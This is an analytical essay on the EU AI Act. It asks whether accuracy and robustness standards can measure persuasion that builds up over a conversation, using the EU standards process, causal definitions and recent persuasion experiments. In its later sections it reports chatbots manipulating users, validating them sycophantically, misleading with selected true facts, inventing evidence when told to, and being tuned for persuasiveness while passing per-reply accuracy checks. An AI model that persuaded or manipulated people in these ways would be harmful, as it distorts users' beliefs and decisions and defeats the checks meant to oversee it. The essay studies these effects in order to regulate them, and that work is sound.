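# Whether accuracy and robustness standards can cover persuasion that happens over a conversation

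## How standards turn accuracy and robustness into legal requirements

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It treats riskier kinds of AI much as older EU laws treat lifts or medical devices. A company may sell a product once it has shown that it meets certain requirements, and technical standards set out how to show this. Two of those requirements are accuracy and robustness (roughly, continuing to perform well when conditions vary or something goes wrong). Engineers usually test them by giving a system many inputs and scoring each output, which suits a program that reads X-rays or sorts job applications. But people talk with chatbots, sometimes for hours, and may come away with different beliefs or plans.

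Suppose a man has €9,000 in savings and owes €9,000 on a credit card at 19% interest. He plans to clear the card, and asks a chatbot what he would give up by not investing the money. The chatbot replies, accurately, that broad share funds have returned about 7% a year over long periods. He mentions that he feels behind his friends, and it answers, kindly and correctly, that people who start earlier tend to end up with more. When he brings up the card again, it tells him that plenty of investors carry some debt. A few replies later, he has put the savings into a fund. The card now costs him €1,710 a year against an expected gain of about €630, which leaves him about €1,080 a year worse off than if he had cleared the card as planned. Neither he nor the chatbot compared the 19% interest with the 7% return, but a grader who checked each reply separately for truth and courtesy would find no fault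 in any of them.

The grader's score is a reply-level measure, a rating of one output or an average of such ratings. What happened to the man is a conversation-level effect, a change in what a person believes, feels or does that a whole exchange causes, compared with a stated alternative (here, no conversation). Whether a legal duty to be accurate and robust can cover such an effect depends in large part on what those two words mean, who writes the tests, and which products have to pass them.

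### From a requirement to a test

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the essential requirements for high-risk AI systems. The first two cover risk management and data quality, and the last, Article 15, requires a system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article gives no figure for "appropriate". EU lawmakers left that detail to standards, as they usually do.

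The European Commission starts the process by sending a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects, with accuracy and robustness as separate items. Where applicable, the standards must include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as what the field accepts as good practice. That need not include research still at an experimental stage. A committee could therefore leave out a test of changed beliefs as immature and still claim to have met the request.

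JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. A draft normally goes from a working group to a public Enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then to a Formal Vote before publication. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened this route as an exceptional measure. They asked the committee to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of its active experts. They also allowed a draft with a positive Enquiry result to skip the Formal Vote, in which case the committee deals with the Enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. If the accuracy or robustness drafts skip the vote, someone who objects at the Enquiry that the drafts ignore long conversations may have to wait for that next version.

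A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains its legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Before citing it, the Commission checks the text against its request and the requirements the standard aims to cover. A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may also prove compliance in another way, but few companies would choose the extra work and uncertainty.

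The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirements. Each standard must include an annex, called Annex Z, with a table that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirement that it covers only in part or not at all. Suppose an accuracy standard contains only reply-level measures. If its Annex Z lists the accuracy requirement as fully covered, a provider that passes the tests has the presumption, regardless of how its chatbot affects people over twenty replies. If the drafters instead record conversation-level effects as a gap, the provider gets no presumption on that point and must produce its own evidence. The drafters can record such a gap only if the legal requirement extends to those effects.

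The last step before sale is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets its requirements. Depending on the product, the provider does this itself or involves an outside body. For AI inside a product that already has its own EU safety law, the assessment is part of that law's procedure. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside body if it follows harmonised standards, meaning those that the Commission requested and cited. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets a manufacturer of a high-risk product use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all the AI requirements.

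Providers of stand-alone systems mostly assess themselves. Biometric systems are the only stand-alone systems on the European Parliament and Council's list of categories for which outside assessors can seek designation. The provider of a high-risk chatbot outside biometrics would therefore normally run the standard's tests itself, and no one else would have to review the chatbot's conversations before launch. Authorities can investigate after launch. If the same company makes the chatbot and its underlying general-purpose model, the investigating authority is now usually the Commission's AI Office.

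### Which systems Article 15 binds

Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in one of two ways.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is under Annex I of the Act, which lists existing EU product laws. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery, and a chatbot that counts as a medical device can qualify in the same way. The 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component. A system that only provides user assistance or convenience, with no bearing on safety, no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A conversational assistant in a household appliance will therefore usually not be high-risk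 under Annex I.

Annex III provides the other route. It names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas qualifies only if its intended purpose matches a specific use on the list, such as scoring exams or sorting CVs. The intended purpose is the use the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Even if the use matches, the provider can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as a narrow procedural one, if the system does not profile people.

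The list in Annex III is selective, as the case of the man with the credit card shows. A bank's system for estimating whether he will repay a loan is high-risk because the list includes assessing creditworthiness. The chatbot that talked him out of repaying his debt doesn't assess anyone, and the list doesn't include giving people ideas about their savings or keeping them company, which is what companion apps (chatbots sold as friends or partners) are for.

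Some conversational systems do count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many examples and classify those closest to conversation and influence as follows.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that political actors use to win voters for a candidate or policy | Yes | Its purpose is to influence votes |
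| AI application that matches a voter's views to a party | Yes | Its recommendations can steer the voter's choice |
| General chatbot that declines to give voting advice | No | It has a sufficient safeguard against electoral use |
| Election authority's chatbot with polling dates and places | No | It gives neutral information |
| General recommender that also shows political content | No | Any influence on opinions is incidental |
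| Smart watch that infers mood from voice or heart rate | Yes | It recognises emotions from biometric data |

The European Commission treats an election-related system as high-risk when it is "directed towards electoral influence, not merely … incidentally capable of it", regardless of the actual result after deployment. A campaign chatbot is therefore high-risk even if it changes nobody's mind, while a general recommender that accidentally shifts many opinions is not. This test is an awkward fit for conversation-level effects, because what happens to people plays no part in deciding whether this class of system must meet Article 15.

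Like the watch in the example, a companion app that infers sadness from the sound of a user's voice would presumably be high-risk, since it also draws on biometric data. An app that infers the same sadness from typed words would not be, which is odd because it may be just as good at keeping a lonely person talking. The requirements would attach to the first app because it recognises emotions, regardless of how it uses what it infers.

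The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, and it reviews the list every year. But Article 7 of the Act limits additions to the eight existing areas. Companionship as such does not fall under any of them, so Parliament and Council would probably have to amend the Act to include companion apps.

Rules for general-purpose models, the large models that most chatbots run on, are in a different chapter of the Act and do not fill the gap. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for those models. It refers providers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The Act also bans some harmful manipulation by any AI system, high-risk or not, but a ban works differently from a requirement that a product meets by passing tests.

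### Whether the Commission's guidelines widen the class

The draft guidelines date from 19 May 2026, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by a group that supports democracy, puts adoption of the final text at the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market surveillance authorities will probably still follow the guidelines.

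The European Commission's draft guidelines could bring general chatbots into the high-risk class. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and so class it as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service will not help if the provider's advertising promotes them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, interprets this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The firm adds that many providers advertise their products for recruitment and public-sector decisions, which makes the presumption hard to escape with a disclaimer.

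Read literally, the paragraph would bring several of the best-known chatbots under Article 15, but that might not help the man with the credit card. His chatbot would be high-risk because someone might use it to screen job applicants or score exams, and the Act applies its requirements in light of a system's intended purpose. A provider could therefore argue that the tests should cover only the listed uses and not chats about savings. One could also argue that a provider that presents its system as suitable for everything has made every use an intended purpose, and so should have evidence of accuracy for those chats too. The draft's general principles do not settle the question. A provider can avoid it altogether by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials, and most will have good reason to try.

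Elections are a narrower case. EPD reads the draft to mean that a general chatbot with no safeguard against election questions can count as a voter advice tool, and complains that this is "somewhat buried in the drafting". The reading is plausible but depends on combining two passages. In one, the Commission excludes chatbots with sufficient safeguards from the class, but it doesn't say there that all others are included, and it requires a specific intention to influence votes. Only the paragraph on broad marketing attributes that intention to a provider that never declared it. EPD wants the final text to state the rule openly and specify which safeguards are enough.

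Under the current draft, most companion apps remain outside the high-risk class. A provider that sells a chatbot as a friend is not presenting it as a tool for every context, so the paragraph on broad marketing does not apply. Some general chatbots may enter the class because of how their providers advertise them. If a business turns a general chatbot into a high-risk tool, such as a job interviewer, the business takes on the provider's duties for that use.

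### The amended dates

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into Annex I products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Missing standards were a main reason the timetable changed. The European Parliament and Council cite the late arrival of standards and guidance, along with the slow creation of national authorities, as a threat to the original timetable. By then, CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, April 2025 under the Commission's first request and August 2025 under the second. After the October 2025 measures, they aimed for the last quarter of 2026. According to European Parliament Research, by late October 2026 they had published one standard, on providers' quality management,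 and were still developing the rest. The Commission's request, as adopted in 2025, expires on 28 February 2027.

The delay gives people who want conversation-level tests in the accuracy and robustness standards some time to argue for them, though the shortened procedure leaves fewer occasions to do so. The new dates also come with a grace period: a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Chatbot makers replace their models often, so the grace period may be short for them, but the amendment and its recitals contain no guidance on whether a new model behind the same chat window counts as a significant change.

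## What makes an effect belong to a conversation and not to a reply

The man who put his savings into a fund ended up worse off than if he had paid off his credit card. Whether the chatbot caused this depends on what he would have done without it, which nobody can observe. He might have changed his mind anyway, after an evening with friends or after seeing an advert for the same fund.

### The effect as a difference between two averages

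Statisticians handle this problem with potential outcomes, a notation that gives each person one outcome for every treatment she might receive, although she only ever receives one. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025), a paper on accountability for AI systems, uses it to define the effect on one individual as Y(1) − Y(0). Since one of those two values always stays unknown, a test has to work with averages over groups:

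Effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Y is the outcome, such as whether a person repays her card debt or how strongly she supports a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Y(1) is her outcome if she talks with the system, and Y(0) is her outcome if she gets the comparator, which might be no conversation, a leaflet or a human adviser. E[ ] is the average over a defined group of people, such as adults with card debt. If testers randomly assign people to the system or the comparator, the two groups tend to be alike at the start, so their observed average outcomes can be used to estimate E[Y(1)] and E[Y(0)].

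A chatbot's measured effect depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that 30 of 100 people who talk with a chatbot invest their savings and leave their debt unpaid. Among 100 comparable people who read a debt charity's leaflet, 10 do so, and among 100 who get nothing, 25 do. The chatbot's effect is 20 percentage points compared with the leaflet and 5 compared with nothing. Both figures are correct, but a provider would presumably rather publish the 5. The choice of comparison can even make an influential system look harmless. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with information cards that argued for the same side, and in one health test the cards strengthened beliefs in more people than the chatbot did.

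The formula measures the size of a change, not whether it is good or bad. Judging that requires a view of what is better for the person. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a common account of harm, in which a decision harms someone if and only if she would have been better off without it. This account works well for money but less well for votes, because people disagree about which result is better. For votes, a tester might have to treat any large shift as unwanted.

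We can also apply the formula to a single reply by swapping it for another and leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. In the card example, the man probably wouldn't have changed his plan after reading any one of the chatbot's remarks by itself. An effect belongs to the conversation when it comes from the replies together, in the order and at the times the person received them.

### Accumulation, selection and adaptation

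Reply-level scores can miss the effect of rare faults adding up over a long conversation. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies contain a fault, such as a false statement. If faults are independent, the chance that 40 replies contain none is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%. About 33% of 40-reply conversations therefore contain at least one fault, although the system scores 99% on individual replies.

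If faults occur independently, a tester who wants at most 1% of 40-reply conversations to contain one can require a rate of no more than about 0.025% per reply, or one in 4,000. Without independence, the rate per reply gives only a range for the share of conversations with a fault. At a rate of 1% per reply, that share could be as low as 1%, if every reply in the affected conversations is faulty, or as high as 40%, if no conversation has more than one fault.

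First replies may give the wrong rate for this sum. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, mainly scores first replies, but it adds 229 real conversations that began cleanly and went wrong later. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that the safety scores of models deliberately steered towards harmful traits fell after the second turn, while the ordinary model's scores stayed high. Models built to misbehave are weak evidence about commercial products, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that faults in one reply are independent of faults in the next. A tester can avoid assuming independence by measuring, at each turn, how many of the conversations that are still clean go wrong. Multiplying the shares that stay clean at each turn then gives the share that stay clean throughout. This takes more work, but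 the grader still marks one reply at a time.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries about harm that builds up over weeks or months of "seemingly insignificant" exchanges, in which a chatbot keeps reinforcing a user's low mood. Adding up the faults in individual replies would miss this harm if a grader found no fault in any of them, because the total would be zero even after a year.

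Replies that contain no errors can still mislead through the facts they select. Suppose ten true facts bear on a decision, five on each side. One system gives all ten, while another gives only the five in favour. A grader who checks only whether each statement is true gives both systems 100%. Because the scores are identical, no measure calculated from them can show that the second system left out five facts.

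A grader could catch the omission if someone wrote down the ten facts beforehand. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) uses a test of this sort, with 160 invented scenarios that each have three facts for a decision and three against. Its measure of selection starts from the share of favourable facts that a reply mentions minus the share of adverse ones. For the ten facts, that difference is 0 for the balanced system and 1 for the one-sided system. The language models tested in the paper mentioned nearly all the facts even when told to promote something, but they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and to choose wording that suited the goal, most of which a count of facts would have missed.

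Conversations outside a laboratory have no preset list of relevant facts. The relevant facts depend on the person (a 19% interest rate matters to someone who is paying it), and each new message can add more. The selection of facts can also happen across several replies. If a system offers one fact at a time, no single reply looks lopsided, even if the first five facts all favour the same side and the person then stops reading.

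A chatbot can adapt its argument when a person admits to feeling behind his friends. A printed leaflet can also be selective, but it cannot adapt to the reader in this way. Each of the chatbot's replies depends on what the person has revealed or conceded, and what the person reveals depends on earlier replies. A fixed list of test prompts, however long, shows only how a system answers messages that a tester wrote, not how it answers the messages that its own replies would have drawn out of someone.

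Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show in a simulation how selection and adaptation can work together without a single false statement. A simulated user wonders which of two claims is true and starts at 50%. In each round:

1. She voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
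2. The chatbot sees two random pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with a probability of 60% and to the falsehood with a probability of 40%.
3. The chatbot mentions one of the two pieces.
4. She updates her belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot chose at random.

A chatbot that chooses at random between two pieces of evidence will mention evidence for the falsehood 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that tends to agree with the user at the expense of truth or of her interests, mentions whichever piece better supports what she has just said. When she voices the falsehood, she hears true evidence for it unless both pieces point the other way, which means she hears it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Each such piece multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5, which makes her more likely to voice it again in the next round. Once she has heard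 twelve more pieces for the falsehood than for the truth, she is over 99% sure of it.

The user in this model reasons perfectly but gets all her evidence from the chatbot. Real people reason less well and can look things up, so the simulation shows that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is. Averages can also hide the effect. In one variant, the chatbot always validates the user and may invent its evidence. Half the users then become sure of the truth and the other half of the falsehood. Their average belief is still 50%, so a test that compared average belief with and without the conversation would find no effect. Counting the users who became 99% sure of something false would reveal an effect of 50 percentage points.

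### Why equal scores allow unequal effects

Selection and adaptation resist arithmetic for a reason that one can set out in steps:

1. A reply-level score depends only on the reply and on the reference against which a grader checks it.
2. An average of such scores depends on nothing further.
3. The effect of a conversation also depends on the person and on the comparator.
4. Two people can receive the same replies, checked against the same references, and differ in their circumstances or in what they would otherwise have done.
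5. Equal scores are therefore compatible with unequal effects.

Suppose the man with the credit card never mentioned his interest rate, and a second man, whose card charges 0% for the next three years, had exactly the same conversation. The second man can expect to gain about €630 a year by investing while the offer lasts, whereas the first can expect to lose about €1,080 a year. The two transcripts must still get the same score because they are identical.

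One could question step 1. A grader could include the person in the reference and ask whether a reply was right for a man who pays 19%. This would be an improvement, and it would penalise a chatbot that never asked about the rate. But the grader would need to know things about the man that may not be in the conversation, and the mark would still only assess the advice, which he may ignore if it is good or follow with a sensible decision even if it is bad.

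The argument is compatible with scores carrying some information about effects, given further assumptions. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) deals with models whose predictions people use to make decisions. It starts from a framework in which outcomes can differ even when predictions are identical, then adds the assumption that outcomes when a new model predicts correctly are no worse than under a model that predicted incorrectly. With this assumption, accuracy figures can narrow the range of possible effects. The assumption seems plausible for a program that predicts which patients will get worse. It is much less plausible for conversation, since someone who hears only five true facts on one side may end up worse off than someone who hears all ten facts with a small error in one of them.

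Computer scientists faced a similar difficulty with security rules. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes rules that can be checked on each run of a program separately from rules about the whole set of runs, which it calls hyperproperties. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is the first kind, because a program obeys it if every run does. An average response time of at most one second over all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how slow the others are. So is the rule that commands from users with secret clearance must not affect what ordinary users see, because checking it means comparing one run with another that leaves out the secret commands.

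A conversation-level effect is a difference between what happens when people talk with a system and what happens when they don't. A reviewer can check the rule "No reply contains a false statement" one transcript at a time. But checking that "people who talk with this system are no more likely to leave expensive debt unpaid" requires comparing what people do with and without the system, and no single transcript can show both.

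Clarkson and Schneider also point out that restricting a program to fewer of its permitted behaviours cannot break a rule about single runs, but can break a hyperproperty. For example, a chatbot that picks at random from the ten facts is balanced over many conversations. If an update removes the five facts against the decision, the chatbot is no longer balanced, even though it gives no new replies and every remaining reply still passes. A provider that re-tested only new behaviour would have nothing to test and would miss the change.

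The parallel is imperfect. An engineer can restart a program from the same state and change one input, but a person can't be restarted, so a test on people has to compare groups. Still, engineers are used to comparing runs. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, counts robustness itself as a hyperproperty because it concerns how far a system departs from its expected behavior when something disturbs it.

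### Whether a grader could read the whole transcript

A person or a language model could grade the entire conversation instead of marking replies one at a time. The grader would probably notice that the chatbot had never asked about the interest rate and had played down the man's debt when he raised it again. Whole-transcript grading therefore addresses much of the problem of selection and adaptation, and a standard that required it would be much better than one that graded only single replies.

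A transcript seldom shows how a conversation changed the person. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to grade 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that users might come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own or act against their values. The researchers could mostly measure only the potential for these harms, because transcripts seldom reveal a user's values or later actions. Some users came back and said they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. Others may have had similar regrets without mentioning them, so the researchers regard their count of actual harm as a likely minimum.

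Even a user who reports everything cannot show what would have happened without the conversation. If the man writes that he has bought the fund, the grader learns Y(1) and can only guess at Y(0). Asking people for their views before and after the conversation helps if those views would otherwise have stayed the same. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) relied on this assumption in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* when they left out a group with no relevant conversation. Earlier studies with the same method had found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about something else. The assumption is reasonable for a single session. Over several months of companionship, however, people's views and moods change for many other reasons, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute all of those changes to the chatbot.

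Grading transcripts for manipulative tactics can stand in for measuring effects only if the tactics predict the effects well enough. Akbulut and colleagues had hoped to find such a link. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, and in some conversations also told it to use manipulative tactics. On public policy topics, a language model acting as judge found at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in 30.3% of replies with that instruction and 8.8% without it. However, participants' beliefs and actions did not differ significantly between the two groups, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction.

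The study tested only one model with one list of tactics, and its judge graded individual replies. In finance and health, the instruction to manipulate did raise the effect on one measure in each area. A grader with the full transcript and a better list might predict effects more reliably, but researchers could establish that only by measuring effects on people, and they would have to check again as models and users changed. Until then, a transcript grade is evidence of how a system treats people. That evidence is worth having in itself, because trying to manipulate someone is objectionable even if the attempt fails.

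### Persuasion and its neighbours

A large effect can be good, as when a chatbot helps many smokers quit. A test therefore has to specify which influence is unwanted, but the usual terms for unwanted influence overlap.

Persuasion here means any change that communication causes in what someone believes or does, whether by fair or unfair means. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The broader sense suits measurement better because a tester can measure a change before anyone has agreed on whether the means were fair.

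Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to fear among its signs, but fear is sometimes the right response to the facts. Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells a father who smokes that he may not live to see his daughter grow up. The remark is relevant to his decision and affects him where he is most vulnerable. Whether it is manipulation seems to depend on whether he would still accept it as a reason once he had calmed down, and we can't establish that from a transcript or a change in his smoking.

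Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, is harder to classify. Costello and colleagues told a model to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, and it still raised belief in them somewhat. They distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. A model that obeyed this instruction did not deceive anyone if deception requires a false statement, but either it or the people who instructed it did if deception requires only a deliberate attempt to create a false belief.

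Nudging changes how choices are presented, for instance by making one option the default, without removing any of them. (Removing options by force is coercion.) In conversation, presentation is hard to separate from argument. Giannouris and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that describes a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900", which keeps the figure but adds an opinion. Putting the benefits before the risks is harder to classify, because every answer has to put something first. One could call the order a nudge and object to it only when it serves the seller's interest rather than the buyer's.

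Sycophancy differs from ordinary persuasion because it doesn't push toward a fixed conclusion. The chatbot in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues favors neither of the two claims and supports whichever one the user voiced last. Suppose a woman who is 60% sure that her sister has cheated her talks to such a chatbot and comes away 99% sure. Nobody set out to convince her, so a definition of persuasion that requires an aim would exclude her case. The formula includes it because her confidence changed and would not have changed without the conversation.

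Emotional dependence is a lasting state and need not involve any particular belief. Sharma and colleagues grade attachment from pleasant routines, through remarks such as "you understand me better than anyone", to users who say they don't know who they are without the chatbot. They treat attachment as a risk factor for harm, not as harm in itself. Krook similarly argues that people who depend on someone emotionally are easier to exploit. A widower might talk to a companion app every evening, feel less lonely and gradually stop going to choir practice, without the app ever suggesting that he stay at home. A grader may then find no act of persuasion. But if similar widowers without the app keep going to choir, his absence from choir is part of a conversation-level effect, and so is his better mood.

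## What experiments show about persuasion, truth and long conversations

The man with the savings and the widower are fictional, but since late 2024 researchers have recruited tens of thousands of real people to talk with chatbots and measured what changed. In most of these experiments, the model was instructed to argue for one side, unlike the chatbot in the savings example, and the researchers usually measured the effects within minutes. Several teams also checked how accurate the models were while persuading people, which gives some idea of how much an accuracy test would catch.

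### Persuasion by volume of facts

The largest study comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK, across 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade each person of an assigned position in a conversation of two to ten turns, which lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points.

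Some participants read a 200-word argument by a model instead of talking with it. Conversation moved people more than the written argument did, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5, both OpenAI models. These figures imply that the written argument moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A tester who showed people a single message and measured their reactions would have found roughly 70% of the effect, which is more than the savings example might lead one to expect from single-output testing. But this test requires human readers, and grading the message only for truth would not measure how much either the message or the conversation persuades people.

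The researchers also tested why some conversations persuaded more than others. They had the models try eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and offering lots of facts and evidence worked best. Models given that instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models information about the participant, such as her initial opinion and her reasons for it, added less than half a point on average. This is evidence against the common fear that chatbots persuade mainly by tailoring their case to a person's profile. But all the models could respond to what people typed, and this adaptation may explain part of why conversation persuaded more than the written argument.

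The extra facts were less reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the ratings of a model with web search against those of professional fact-checkers, then used the model to rate 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The researchers also estimated what the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would do. The last two rows of this table come from multiplying their figures.

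| | Average version | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that are inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |
| Accurate claims per conversation | about 4.7 | about 15.5 |

Inaccuracy rose along with persuasion but doesn't seem to have caused it. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, a larger share of its claims were inaccurate, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the versions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. If a provider removed every inaccurate claim from the most persuasive conversations, about 15 accurate ones would remain in each, more than three times as many as in an average conversation. Much of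 the persuasive effect would probably remain too.

An accuracy check would still catch some of the cases that matter. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points further than the August 2024 release, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower, a drop that most accuracy tests would detect. Other changes would be harder to detect. In one experiment, the researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one predicted to shift their opinion most. This made two freely downloadable models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models on past persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion about the same. A provider could therefore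 improve a poor accuracy score without making its chatbot less persuasive.

The institute's later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared models with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the models beat the debaters and professional canvassers by about 5 points in nearly 20,000 conversations, and also got people to give more real money to charity. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which reviews two years of work with over 80,000 participants in dozens of studies, lists the finding that models outperformed human experts among its main results. That finding applies to short text conversations, where debaters can't use their voices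 or faces, which are some of their best tools.

### What is left when the model must tell the truth

Costello and colleagues came closest to testing an accuracy rule directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. Of the theories, 91% were classed as false in fact-checks. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the model was told to argue for the theory.

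| Model | Change in belief (points) | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The accuracy instruction, a few words added to GPT-4o's instructions, cut how far the model pushed people towards conspiracy theories by about 60%. The model remained almost as good at arguing people out of them (11.0 points, against 12.9 for the standard version).

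Part of the fall, though, came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. It often argued against the theory instead as it brought in accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the model did argue for the theory, Costello and colleagues found that it kept 64% of the standard version's effect. That figure is a better guide to how much persuasion can survive an accuracy rule, because someone who wanted to mislead people with true statements could choose a model that follows instructions more reliably. The model still made a few false claims despite the accuracy instruction, but these can't explain the whole effect, because belief rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations.

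The two sides became similar in accuracy under the accuracy instruction when their claims were checked one by one. The model's claims scored an average of 85.6 out of 100 when it argued for the theories and 89.9 when it argued against them. A standard with a pass mark of 85 would have passed both sides, although the first was leading people towards theories that were nearly all false.

The newer models show that the share of false claims a model makes can be only loosely related to how much it persuades. Less than half of Claude's claims were false, compared with nearly nine in ten of Gemini's, yet Claude changed people's beliefs more. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories. In doing so, it met a stricter requirement, that the conclusion be true as well as each claim. A standard could impose that requirement for conspiracy theories, but it would be little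 use for a vote or a choice between two sound investments, where neither conclusion is the true one.

Participants were no better than a claim-by-claim checker at noticing the problem. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against, and said they learned more new information from them. Their trust in AI also rose more after hearing the arguments in favour. A customer satisfaction survey would therefore have favoured the model that misled people. One reason may be that all the participants had picked a theory they half believed, so the model arguing against it had to contradict them.

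Two further findings are more reassuring. After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. Outside a laboratory, however, nobody follows a misleading conversation with a correction, and a misleading conversation built from true claims would contain few false ones to correct. People were also much less willing to post in favour of a conspiracy theory than to believe in it a little more, a difference that a test of belief alone would have missed. When the newer models argued against a theory, the share of people who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

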